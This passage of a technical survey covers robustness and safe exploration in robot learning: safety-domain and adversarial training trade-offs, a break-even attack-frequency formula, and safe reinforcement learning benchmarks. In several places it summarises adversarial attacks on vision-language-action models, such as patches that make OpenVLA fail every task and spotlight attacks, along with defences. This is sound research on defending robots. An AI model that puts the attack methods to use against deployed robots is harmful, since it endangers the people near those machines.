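$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[R(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\big(W_1(\theta)+\dots+W_k(\theta)\big)\Big],\qquad W_j(\theta)=\max_{x\in D_j}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),z_j\big)$$

The first term, $R(\theta)$, is the average error on the training examples. Each $D_j$ is a safety domain, a set of inputs for which the designers require the output $z_j$, and $W_j$ is the network's worst error in that domain. One domain might contain every laser scan with an object just ahead, and the required output would be anything except driving forward. The second term averages these worst errors over the $k$ domains, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Adversarial training is the special case in which the first term is absent and each domain is a small neighbourhood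 around one training example.

Training continues until the worst error in every domain is below a threshold $\delta$. Lechner and colleagues assume that the network's overall training error stays above $\delta$, and that the network does no better on new data than on its training data. It follows that the expected error is at most $\delta$ inside the domains and at least $\delta$ outside them. The proof is short and depends heavily on these assumptions, so the experiment matters more than the theorem.

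They also argue that the new errors should cluster near the edges of the domains. This also requires assuming that training on one input does not affect performance on distant ones and that retraining alone adds no errors. An error far from every domain would then also occur in a network trained without any domains, so the safety training could not have caused it.

The errors can be transient, conditional or systematic. A transient error is a large error on one input when the network handles all nearby inputs correctly. For example, the robot might misread a single camera frame as the signal to start and set off while its operator stands still. A conditional error is a high average error on one set of inputs and a low one elsewhere, as when a robot drives well in the open but fails among boxes. A systematic error affects every input. A hypothetical example is a robot that always steers too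 far to the left.

Lechner and colleagues prove that transient and systematic errors are extreme cases of conditional errors. A transient error affects a single input, and a systematic error affects all inputs. Adversarial training places many small domains across the data, so it can produce either extreme.

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. One network, fine-tuned on 1,825 images, classified camera images as a start gesture, a stop gesture or neither. The team trained this network adversarially with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, 1 or 2, where 0 means ordinary training. The other network, trained on 2,705 examples, turned 541 laser distances into one of seven movement commands.

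The laser network had to obey a rule against driving forward into an object. At safety level 1, the rule applied if three neighbouring laser rays measured less than 20 cm and the others measured up to 3 m. At level 2, one ray under 20 cm was enough, and level 3 extended the range of the other rays to 4 m. The team enforced these levels with a method that computes an upper bound on the error across a whole domain, which proves that the network obeys the rule. They then ran each version of each network through seven standard scenarios.

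| Network and training | Accuracy on ordinary validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Camera, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Laser, ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios completed |
| Laser, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Laser, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Laser, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

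The 18 misread gestures were spread across all seven scenarios, which fits the prediction of transient errors. Each one switched the robot on or off without a command. The laser network's errors were conditional. At level 1 the robot failed to get around boxes and along a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate. All these failures happened while it was driving forward, close to the edge of the safety domains.

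The ordinary laser network completed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues found a laser scan showing a large object 10 cm ahead for which the network output "forward". The safety-trained networks provably could not make this error.

With only seven scenarios, the difference between completing seven and completing five could be due to chance. If two failures were distributed at random among 14 runs, both would fall on the level 1 network 23% of the time. The drop from seven completed scenarios to zero and the rise from 2 misread gestures to 18 are too large to attribute to chance.

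### Newer training methods

In the 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether later advances had removed the loss. They trained 456 models with five kinds of improvement: larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, more careful training settings, and adversarial weight perturbation, which also adds adversarial noise to the network's parameters during training.

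In the first task, a network trained on summer and winter images steered a simulated car using camera images. For each model and attack limit, the team ran 200 simulations in those seasons and 200 in autumn or at night, and counted how often the car left the road. Most of the ordinary models completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash, but no model could drive safely after heavy adversarial training. Adversarial training also made driving considerably worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. Robustness to altered pixels therefore did not carry over to a change of season.

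The second task was the gesture recognition from 2021, with 459 new test images. A standard ResNet50, the same type of network as on the robot, classified 93.5% of the new images correctly, but its accuracy on the validation images under attack was 2.3%. Adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 4$ lowered accuracy on the new images to 68.6% and raised accuracy under attack to 77.0%. The best combination of newer methods, a large vision transformer with weight perturbation, reached 88.9% on the new images and 89.7% under attack.

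The third task used the laser network with its safety levels. Making the network about 16 times larger raised its accuracy at level 3 from 51.8% to 53.9%, but imposing level 3 on that larger network had lowered its accuracy by 31 points. At level 2, the larger size raised accuracy by about 2 points and the safety rule lowered it by about 7. No safety-trained network reached 80%, the accuracy the physical robot had needed to drive acceptably.

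Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighs the gain by an order of magnitude. This is fairly accurate for the laser task at its strictest level, if the "gain" is what the newer methods added, but not for the large vision transformer, which lost about 5 points compared with the best ordinary model and gained almost 90 under attack. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen.

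### The break-even attack frequency

Suppose a share $q$ of episodes involves an attack. Let $g$ be the number of failures the training prevents per attacked episode, and $c$ the number of extra failures it causes per ordinary episode. On average, the training prevents $qg$ failures per episode and causes $(1-q)c$. It reduces the total only if $qg > (1-q)c$, which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

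The ResNet50 above lost 24.9 points on ordinary images and gained 74.7 under attack. Its break-even frequency is 24.9/99.6, or 25%, meaning one image in four would have to be an attack. The large vision transformer is compared with the best ordinary model, which scored 94.1% on new images and 0.8% under attack. Here $c$ is 5.2 and $g$ is 88.9, so the break-even frequency is 5.5%. These results are approximate because the ordinary and attacked accuracies come from different sets of images.

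The formula treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure under attack does $w$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even frequency becomes $c/(c+wg)$. The 2021 laser robot at level 1 failed two of seven ordinary scenarios, so $c$ is 2/7. In an invented case where every attack would make the ordinary robot hit someone and no attack would affect the trained one, $g$ is 1. The break-even frequency is then 22% if a collision is no worse than getting stuck in a hallway, and about 0.3% if it is 100 times worse. A robot whose only failure is getting stuck may therefore be worth having where somebody might attack it.

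### Adversaries in simulation

Adversarial training does not always reduce nominal performance. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained two learners together in a physics simulator. One controlled a simulated body, and the other pushed it at chosen points, such as the feet of a walker. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's:

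$$r^{\text{adversary}}_t = -\,r^{\text{controller}}_t$$

Training alternated between improving the controller against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed controller. The adversary kept finding new weaknesses, so the controller couldn't just adapt to one pattern of pushes. Pinto and colleagues limited the adversary's strength because one that is too strong makes learning unstable and can make the task impossible.

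The researchers trained 50 controllers for each task, each from a different random starting point. When no outside force pushed on the robot, the best adversarially trained controller earned about 7% more reward than the best ordinary one on a running task and 8% more on a two-legged walking task. It earned about 1% less on hopping and swimming, and the two tied at balancing a pole. Average reward across the 50 controllers was higher with adversarial training on all four tasks other than pole balancing.

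The adversarially trained controllers also performed better when the simulated bodies became heavier or lighter, or the friction changed. This shows a kind of transfer from one simulation to another. Pinto and colleagues did not test these controllers on a real robot, so the experiment does not show that they would transfer to one. Other teams have since let adversaries act on physical robots.

The type of disturbance probably explains much of the difference from the 2021 result. A push resembles the effect of a slippery floor or a heavy load, so learning to resist it helps a robot in ordinary use. The robot is unlikely to encounter anything like a pattern of tiny pixel changes by chance, and learning to ignore such changes can make it ignore useful detail.

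Research on driving policies, done almost entirely in simulation, suggests the same conclusion. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) and similar projects generate difficult traffic instead of altering pixels. In that paper, a policy trained only on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of normal scenarios and 40.31% of adversarial ones. Adding adversarial scenarios to the training lowered both rates. It lowered them more when the generator produced only scenarios in which a good driver could avoid crashing, because a policy can't learn to avoid a crash that is unavoidable.

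*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares an earlier adversarial method with one that gradually makes the scenarios harder. In replays of normal traffic, the newer policy completed 77% of the route on average, and the earlier one completed 67%. Their collision rates were 16% and 18%, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

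*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that a driving policy trained on altered inputs may mistake altered situations for normal ones, and so fail to learn what is safe when nobody is attacking. The benefit of robustness training also varies between systems. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes cut one planner's collision rate in a simulated crash-avoidance test from 52.7% to 28.2%. A second planner's rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its frontal and side collisions became slightly more common.

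### Robot foundation models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Developers train it on large datasets and then fine-tune it for a particular robot or task. Such models are easy to attack. When Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a small computer-generated patch in the simulated camera view of OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, the model failed every task (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*).

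Their defence fine-tunes only the part of the model that encodes images. If $E$ is the new encoder, $E_0$ the original, $v$ a clean image and $v'$ the same image with a patch, the training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|E(v')-E_0(v)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the encoding of clean images where it was, which protects performance when there is no attack. The second term pulls the encoding of the patched image towards that of the clean one, and $\alpha$ controls the relative weight of the two terms. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Failures under their own attack fell by 34.2 points on average, and failures without an attack rose by 1.6 points. The defended model still failed about two thirds of the attacked tasks.

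*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the model $\pi_0$ against disturbances to its images, instructions and movements. The method keeps the ordinary training objective and repeatedly picks the type of input disturbance that currently harms performance most. Success in undisturbed simulation fell from 96.0% to 95.5%, while average success under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Choosing the input disturbances at random instead made the model slightly worse than the original on both measures.

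Guo and colleagues tested models on a real robot arm after fine-tuning them with 25 demonstrations. Every method succeeded in all undisturbed trials. In one task with disturbances, the original model succeeded 37.5% of the time and the robust one 92.5%. The researchers left external pushes out of the real trials because these could have damaged the robot.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRONG-VLA* that training on clean and disturbed inputs at once pulls the model in opposite directions, because clean inputs reward attention to fine detail while disturbed inputs reward ignoring it. They therefore separate the two, training first on increasingly severe disturbances and then on clean data alone. This raised OpenVLA's success rate by up to 12.6 points under disturbances it had trained on and 7.8 points under new ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable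 Skill*, reuse robustness learned on some tasks to protect a model on others. In trials with a real arm and printed patches, the average success rate rose from 20.3% to 45.8%.

### Whether the loss has shrunk

A loss of 0.5 or 1.6 points is far smaller than the 26 points the gesture network lost in 2021. But a loss may not show up on a benchmark if the tasks don't need whatever the model has stopped using. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found such a case when they defended a VLA called SmolVLA against a coloured spotlight.

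Watanabe and colleagues' first defence randomly changed the hue, brightness and other properties of the training images. This is a rough substitute for adversarial training, since it samples disturbances without searching for the worst one. In simulation it seemed to work very well. On one set of tasks, the spotlight cut the undefended model's success from 89.4% to zero, while the defended model scored 89.8% in normal light and 93.2% under attack. They then tested the defended model on grey images, and it scored 90.5%, which showed that it had learned to ignore colour.

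The researchers next had a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball of identical shape. In normal light, the undefended model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the defended model in 48.8%, roughly the rate expected from choosing a ball at random. About 90% of the defended model's failures came from grasping the wrong colour. When the researchers repeated the defence but left hue unchanged, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. This fix depended on knowing in advance that hue mattered to the task.

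The break-even formula puts these results on one scale. A negative $c$ means that ordinary performance improved.

| Model and defence | Extra ordinary failures, $c$ (points) | Failures prevented under disturbance, $g$ (points) | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, patches, simulation | 1.6 | 34.2 | 4.5% |
| $\pi_0$, 17 disturbances, simulation | 0.5 | 14.0 | 3.4% |
| SmolVLA, all colours varied, real arm | 30.0 | 16.2 | 65% |
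| SmolVLA, hue unchanged, real arm | −16.2 | 67.5 | Pays at any frequency |

The loss has therefore shrunk in the best recent work, and sometimes disappeared, but a poorly chosen defence can still cause as large a loss as in 2021. The studies also differ in their robots, tasks and attacks, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from better training methods.

How easily the same threshold is reached depends on the disturbance. Dim light, clutter and oddly worded instructions could easily affect more than 3.4% of a household robot's tasks. An attacker with a specially printed patch would have to interfere with about one task in 22 before the OpenVLA defence prevented as much harm as it caused, unless failures under attack were much more harmful than ordinary ones.

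## Simulation comparisons of safer exploration methods

Unlike adversarial training, exploration on real hardware causes harm while the robot learns. This harm adds to the left side of the break-even inequality. Researchers trying to reduce it usually compare exploration methods in simulation.

### Three measures

These studies define an unsafe event in advance, such as touching an obstacle or exceeding a speed limit, and call it a violation. They can count violations during training as a proxy for harm during training, and violations by the finished policy as a proxy for harm in later use. They can also record how much reward the finished policy earns.

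A method can stay within safety limits but perform its task poorly, or it can finish training within the limits after exceeding them along the way. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both problems in a benchmark of eight simulated tasks. In one task, a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping two feet off the ground. A method called FOCOPS stayed well within the safety limit but earned a reward of 0.4, compared with 16.8 for a learner that ignored safety. In another, a humanoid had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Of the four methods tracked throughout training, three exceeded the permitted number of violations along the way, although all four finished within it.

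To capture this, Tomilin and colleagues measure the average excess over the whole of training:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

$C(t)$ is the cost of violations per episode at time $t$, $d$ is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess over the limit was half the limit. Costs below the limit cannot offset costs above it, because the formula counts them as zero excess.

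### Penalties that adjust themselves

The most common approach starts from the constrained decision process described earlier, which limits the expected cost of an episode to $b$. It puts a price on cost, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ V_r^{\pi}-\lambda\,(V_c^{\pi}-b)$$

1. The robot runs its current policy and records rewards and costs.
2. The learner changes the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
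3. If the cost was above the limit, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the excess. If it was below, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero.
4. The robot runs the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the limit is 25 units per 1,000-step episode, or 0.025 per step, and the first policy incurs a cost of 0.1 per step. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and moves by three times the excess, the first update raises it to 3 × 0.075 = 0.225. Violations carried no penalty before that update, so the method reacts only after the robot has caused some. $\lambda$ also keeps rising until the cost is back under the limit, and by then it may be too high. If so, the robot becomes overcautious, $\lambda$ falls, and violations return.

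Engineers have tried to reduce this oscillation with techniques from control theory. The classical method adds up past excesses. A refinement called PID also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) compares both with a newer controller, ADRC, on four simulated driving tasks. On one task, the violation rate during training was 80.9% with the classical method, 72.3% with PID and 47.1% with ADRC. On two of the other tasks, PID had a higher rate than the classical method. Even ADRC's rates ranged from 21% to 50%, which would be unacceptable if each violation damaged a real car.

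A hard rule can prevent safety violations that a penalty allows. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a Lagrangian penalty with an override that replaces any action predicted to break a safety condition at the next step. On a simulated quadrotor, the penalized learner broke the condition in up to 35.4% of cases, while the override prevented every violation by construction. The penalized learners also did 21–52% worse on the task, which was to control a system with as few updates as possible. However, the override needs reliable predictions, and the methods below differ mainly in where those predictions come from.

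### A critic that rejects risky actions

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) assume only that the robot receives a signal when it fails. They use these signals to train a safety critic, $Q_C(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ will lead to failure.

1. The critic learns from recorded experience, with an extra term in its training objective:

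$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)$$

Minimizing this term raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the danger of actions that are not in the data.

2. Before each move, the policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out only if $Q_C$ is no higher than a threshold $\epsilon$.
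3. Otherwise the policy proposes another, up to 100 times. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.
4. The learner updates the policy with a Lagrangian penalty on estimated risk, and limits how far each update can move it.

The threshold, $\epsilon=(1-\gamma)(\chi-\hat V_C)$, tightens after failures. Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure rate and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate in the previous round. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a permitted rate of 3%, a previous rate of 1% gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.0002. A previous rate of 5% makes $\epsilon$ negative, and the robot will normally have to choose the least risky action it can find.

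The team tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. A stricter failure limit reduced reward by slowing learning. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, the robots failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, or up to 250,000 steps.

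Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after every update, but the bound is loose. One of its terms is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ limits the size of the update and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in average risk that the update causes in any situation. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is tiny or the critic's overestimation offsets the term.

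### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

Rejecting an action doesn't help if every alternative the policy proposes is also dangerous. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a second policy solely to reduce risk.

1. Before learning the task, people collect examples of violations, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on these examples.
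2. The task policy then proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$, and the critic estimates its risk.
3. The robot acts according to the rule

$$a=\begin{cases}a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon\\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

4. The critic learns from the action the robot actually took. The task policy learns as if the robot had taken the proposed one.

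The last step lets the task policy learn that its risky proposals cause interruptions. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

In six simulated environments, with ten runs each, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the method with five rivals, four of which used the same safety critic. The score was

$$\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

and Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. In a task where an arm had to remove one block without toppling others, it had both the most successes and the fewest violations, so the reduction cost nothing in task performance. When one of the obstacles moved, though, it succeeded less often than the best rival. A version that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment also did much better on the block tasks than one that did not.

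The score can give similar ratings to robots that few owners would consider equivalent. A robot with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, and one with 1,000 successes and 100 violations scores 9.9. The score also leaves out the violations that people staged before the main training. Those were essential, because performance collapsed without pretraining, but the block task needed only about 1,000 recorded steps of them. In most of the remaining violations, the critic had recognized the danger and the recovery policy had taken over, but it could not get the robot to safety.

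### Keeping within constraints known in advance

If engineers can specify the limits beforehand, the robot doesn't have to learn them by breaking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) analyses ATACOM, a method that requires equations for the constraints and for how the robot moves. ATACOM then remaps the learner's actions so that any action the learner chooses is safe.

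1. Engineers write each constraint as $k(s)\le 0$. For a wall one metre away, $k$ could be the distance travelled minus one metre.
2. The controller adds a slack variable $\mu$, the margin that remains, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form the constraint manifold.
3. At each step, it works out the directions of movement that stay on the manifold. The learner chooses freely among these.
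4. It adds one correction for the robot's own drift, such as momentum or gravity, and another that pushes the robot back if it has crossed a limit.

The margin acts as a brake. Take a robot that moves along a line at whatever speed the learner requests. With one standard choice of slack equation, its actual speed is the requested speed multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{\beta\mu}-1}{\sqrt{1+(e^{\beta\mu}-1)^2}}$$

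If $\beta$ is 10 per metre, the robot moves at 86% of the requested speed when it is 10 cm from the wall, 10% when it is 1 cm away, and zero at the wall.

The same brake applies when the robot tries to back away, so it tends to get stuck near the limit and learn slowly. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by applying the brake for each limit only when it calculates that an action would bring the robot closer to that limit. In simulated tasks, the robots learned significantly faster, and some also ended up with better policies. The safety guarantee is the same, but it holds only if the equations are perfect. For bounded disturbances, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove only that violations stay bounded.

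### What fewer violations cost in reward

CRAX is the largest recent comparison. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safety methods and an unconstrained learner for 500 million steps on each task, usually ten times, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table is calculated from their results on the easiest version of four tasks. It shows the share of the unconstrained learner's reward that each method gave up and the share of its cost that each method avoided. P3O raises its penalty whenever cost exceeds the limit, and FOCOPS restricts each policy update while bounding its expected cost.

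| Task | Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 6% of reward for 75% of cost | 8% for 75% | 2% gain for 75% |
| Push a block among hazards | 59% for 92% | 26% for 88% | 0.3% for 89% |
| Reach a target with an arm | 51% for 72% | 52% for 71% | 27% for 71% |
| Run under a speed limit | 55% for 99% | 70% for 98% | 96% for 99.7% |

In the pushing task, the Lagrangian method lost about 6.4% of reward for each 10% reduction in cost, while FOCOPS lost about 0.03%. In the running task, the Lagrangian method lost 5.5% and FOCOPS lost 9.6%, so the better method depends on the task.

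Some of these losses probably come from poor training settings. Tomilin and colleagues found that making each policy update smaller raised the Lagrangian method's reward in the pushing task from 25.3 to 81.2, with almost no change in cost. The unconstrained learner earned 64.5, but they didn't retune it, and it might have improved too. On the hardest version of the first task, P3O earned 56.0 and the unconstrained learner earned 25.7. The unconstrained learner could have behaved as P3O did, so it had failed to find a good policy.

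The ranking also changes when violations during training are counted. Across all 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O had the highest reward among safe policies eight times, FOCOPS six times and the Lagrangian method twice. In the easiest versions, where violations during training were also measured, P3O had the most in nearly every task where any method exceeded the limit. In the running task, its average excess was larger than the limit itself. The Lagrangian method's finished policies were safe in 96% of the combinations and P3O's in 71%, but these percentages exaggerate small differences, because a policy just over the limit, with a cost of 25.2, counts as unsafe.

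P3O's lead in final reward would therefore be a poor reason to choose it for training on a real machine. CRAX doesn't include conservative safety critics, Recovery RL or ATACOM, so it cannot show which of the four mechanisms above is best. Its results do suggest caution about experiments with few runs, such as the four used by Bharadhwaj and colleagues. The margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three runs and 22% with five. CRAX also shows that these methods depend heavily on exact measurements. When the learners received camera images instead, they earned less reward and kept to the limit less reliably, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful.

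### Counting damage instead of violations

A single violation count can miss a trade-off between kinds of damage. In 2017, researchers at Delft compared exploration methods for Leo, a two-legged walking robot, looking at both falls and gearbox fatigue. The gear teeth have a little play and strike each other when they re-engage.

One method added Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random disturbance resembles the one before:

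$$n_{t+1}=(1-\theta)\,n_t+\sigma\,\xi_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ is a fresh random number, $\sigma$ sets its size, and a smaller $\theta$ makes the noise change more slowly. This noise gave the highest reward but also the most falls. Another method tied each action to the previous one and drastically reduced gearbox fatigue, but the robot still fell often. The team then designed four new methods. One of them, which used time-correlated noise, caused less fatigue and fewer falls and earned more reward than the common practice of occasionally choosing a completely random action. Correlation alone is not enough to make exploration safe, since Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise is also correlated.

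Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, simulate damage directly for household robots. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some through force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the loss at each step is

$$d=\Lambda\,\max\big(\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp}-E,\ 0\big)$$

where $F_{\parallel}$ is contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a knock, and $F_{\perp}$ is the rest, as in a squeeze. $E$ is the load the object can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. An egg has a low $E$ and a high $\Lambda$.

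Robots often caused damage in attempts that counted as successes. GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%. The researchers then subtracted simulated damage from the reward. With this penalty, a robot that learned from scratch to place a plate did so safely in over 80% of trials, compared with almost none when the reward covered only the task. Further training with the penalty raised the rate of safe success from 20% to 100% for moving a cup of water, and from 13% to 33% for shelving a cereal box. These results are for finished policies, so they don't show how much the robots broke while learning.

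The team also tested two policies on a real arm. Both had learned in simulation by imitating people, one from ordinary demonstrations and the other from a set without the damaging ones. In 20 trials each, the second policy behaved unsafely, for example by spilling water on a laptop, 15% of the time, compared with 75% for the first. It completed the task 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the first. The robot did no exploring on hardware.

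### Wear, contact and people

Even this damage model leaves out wear. If the threshold $E$ is 50 newtons, a 60-newton knock reduces an object's health, but a million 49-newton knocks do not. Small, repeated loads like these wore down the Open Ant's feet and Leo's gearboxes. People must also set the thresholds by hand for each object, and a value set too high would make a destructive policy look gentle.

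Simulated contact is another weak point in these comparisons. The physics engine behind CRAX does not support some types of collision between rigid bodies. When Tomilin and colleagues ran a matching task in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark, the CRAX robot learned in about half as many steps and exceeded the safety limit by less. The two versions of the learning algorithm also differed, so contact may not fully explain these results. Still, the number of violations a method causes during training depends partly on the simulator.

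None of these tasks includes a person who reacts to the robot. Their hazards either stay still or get in the way without responding as a person would, like the moving obstacle in Recovery RL's block task. Someone in a real kitchen might reach out to catch a falling glass, or stand closer to the robot after a week without accidents. A safety critic trained without people has no data on either situation, and ATACOM can keep the robot away from someone only if engineers have included that person in its constraints.

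## Records of real machines that learned by trial and error

Wear, breakage and the people near a robot are hard to simulate, so evidence about them has to come from real machines. Few teams set out to measure this kind of harm, so most published figures come from papers about a learning algorithm or a new robot design, in which the researchers also noted how often the machine fell, broke or needed help.

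### A four-legged robot that catches itself

Google's trial of a recovery policy produced one of the most detailed records of falls. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kg. Like Recovery RL, the method switches between two policies, but it detects danger with fixed thresholds and a physics model instead of a learned critic.

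1. A learner policy chooses features of the gait, such as how often each leg steps. A conventional controller turns these into motor torques, so the learner never commands a motor directly.
2. The recovery policy takes over when the robot enters the "safety trigger set". For the A1, this means that its body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm, leans more than about 15 degrees, moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or rolls faster than about 29 degrees per second.
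3. The recovery policy keeps control until the physics model predicts that the learner can act for the next $w$ steps without re-entering the trigger set.
4. As in Recovery RL, the learner trains on the actions it proposed. It also loses one point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acted.

With $C_{\text{tri}}$ for the trigger set and $s_t$ for the robot's state, the switching rule is

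$$\text{policy at } t=\begin{cases}\text{recovery} & \text{if } s_t\in C_{\text{tri}}\\ \text{recovery} & \text{if it acted at } t-1 \text{ and the learner would re-enter } C_{\text{tri}} \text{ within } w \text{ steps}\\ \text{learner} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In simulation, the method reduced falls by 48.6% on average compared with earlier methods. Looking further ahead reduced falls. On a "catwalk" task, in which the robot walks with its left and right feet close together, it fell 551 times with no look-ahead, 335 times with a look-ahead of 0.16 seconds and 204 times with 0.32 seconds. With Recovery RL, it fell 603 times. Stricter thresholds also reduced falls, but the strictest threshold earned less than half the reward of the default.

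The real robot learned three tasks.

| Task | Learning time | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy | Skill gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% at first | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps in a row, up from two |

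The times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. According to Yang's summary for Google, the robot could make one jump when it started the last task. That was the only task it had first practised in simulation.

All four falls happened in the balancing task, at a rate of one every seven minutes, compared with about one every 25 minutes over the full 102 minutes. The other two tasks ran for 74 minutes without a fall, which is too short to show that they were safe. A robot that fell twice an hour on average would still have about an 8% chance of not falling in that time.

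Yang and colleagues switched off the look-ahead on the real robot because planning took too much computing time, so the look-ahead can't explain this record. Instead, the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it took over. They had also adjusted the thresholds beforehand while the real robot acted at random, and they don't report how often it fell then.

The hardware comparison with other methods is limited. Yang and colleagues say that most of the alternatives could not complete the ten attempts needed for one policy update without falling, but give no counts. Recovery RL avoided falling during the first update on the catwalk task, but its recovery policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, which left the learner little chance to practise.

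### An arm that keeps within known limits

ATACOM, which restricts a learner to actions that satisfy known constraints, has also run on a real robot. Liu's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* describes an arm that learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. The constraints kept the mallet on the table, the elbow and wrist clear of it, and every joint within its range. A second arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each attempt.

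The policy scored in 86% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones. After 3,000 attempts on the real table, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. This is strong evidence that live training can recover skill lost in the move from simulation. The reported results do not include collision or repair counts, so they can't show how much damage the constraints prevented.

Engineers can also require a safe way to stop. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2022) uses a physics engine to simulate each proposed movement, followed by braking to a halt. The robot makes the movement only if the whole sequence avoids collisions and overloaded joints. Otherwise it brakes along the path checked at the previous step. The guarantee covers fixed obstacles and other robots under the same control, but not people, who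 may move unpredictably. Kiemel and Kröger therefore suggest virtual walls to keep the robot out of areas where obstacles move. Their robots learned in simulation, and a real industrial arm then ran the finished policy.

### Robots that shake and snatch

Before building adversaries in simulation, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta tried physical ones. *Supervision via Competition* (2016) used a two-armed Baxter robot, on which one policy learned to grasp objects and another learned to dislodge them.

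The first adversary shook the arm that held the object, moving it by 25 mm twice a second. It could choose among 15 combinations of hand position and direction. The second adversary used the robot's other arm to grab the object and pull, with 36 possible grips. A grasp that failed counted as 0 in training. A grasp that succeeded counted as

$$1-\alpha\,p$$

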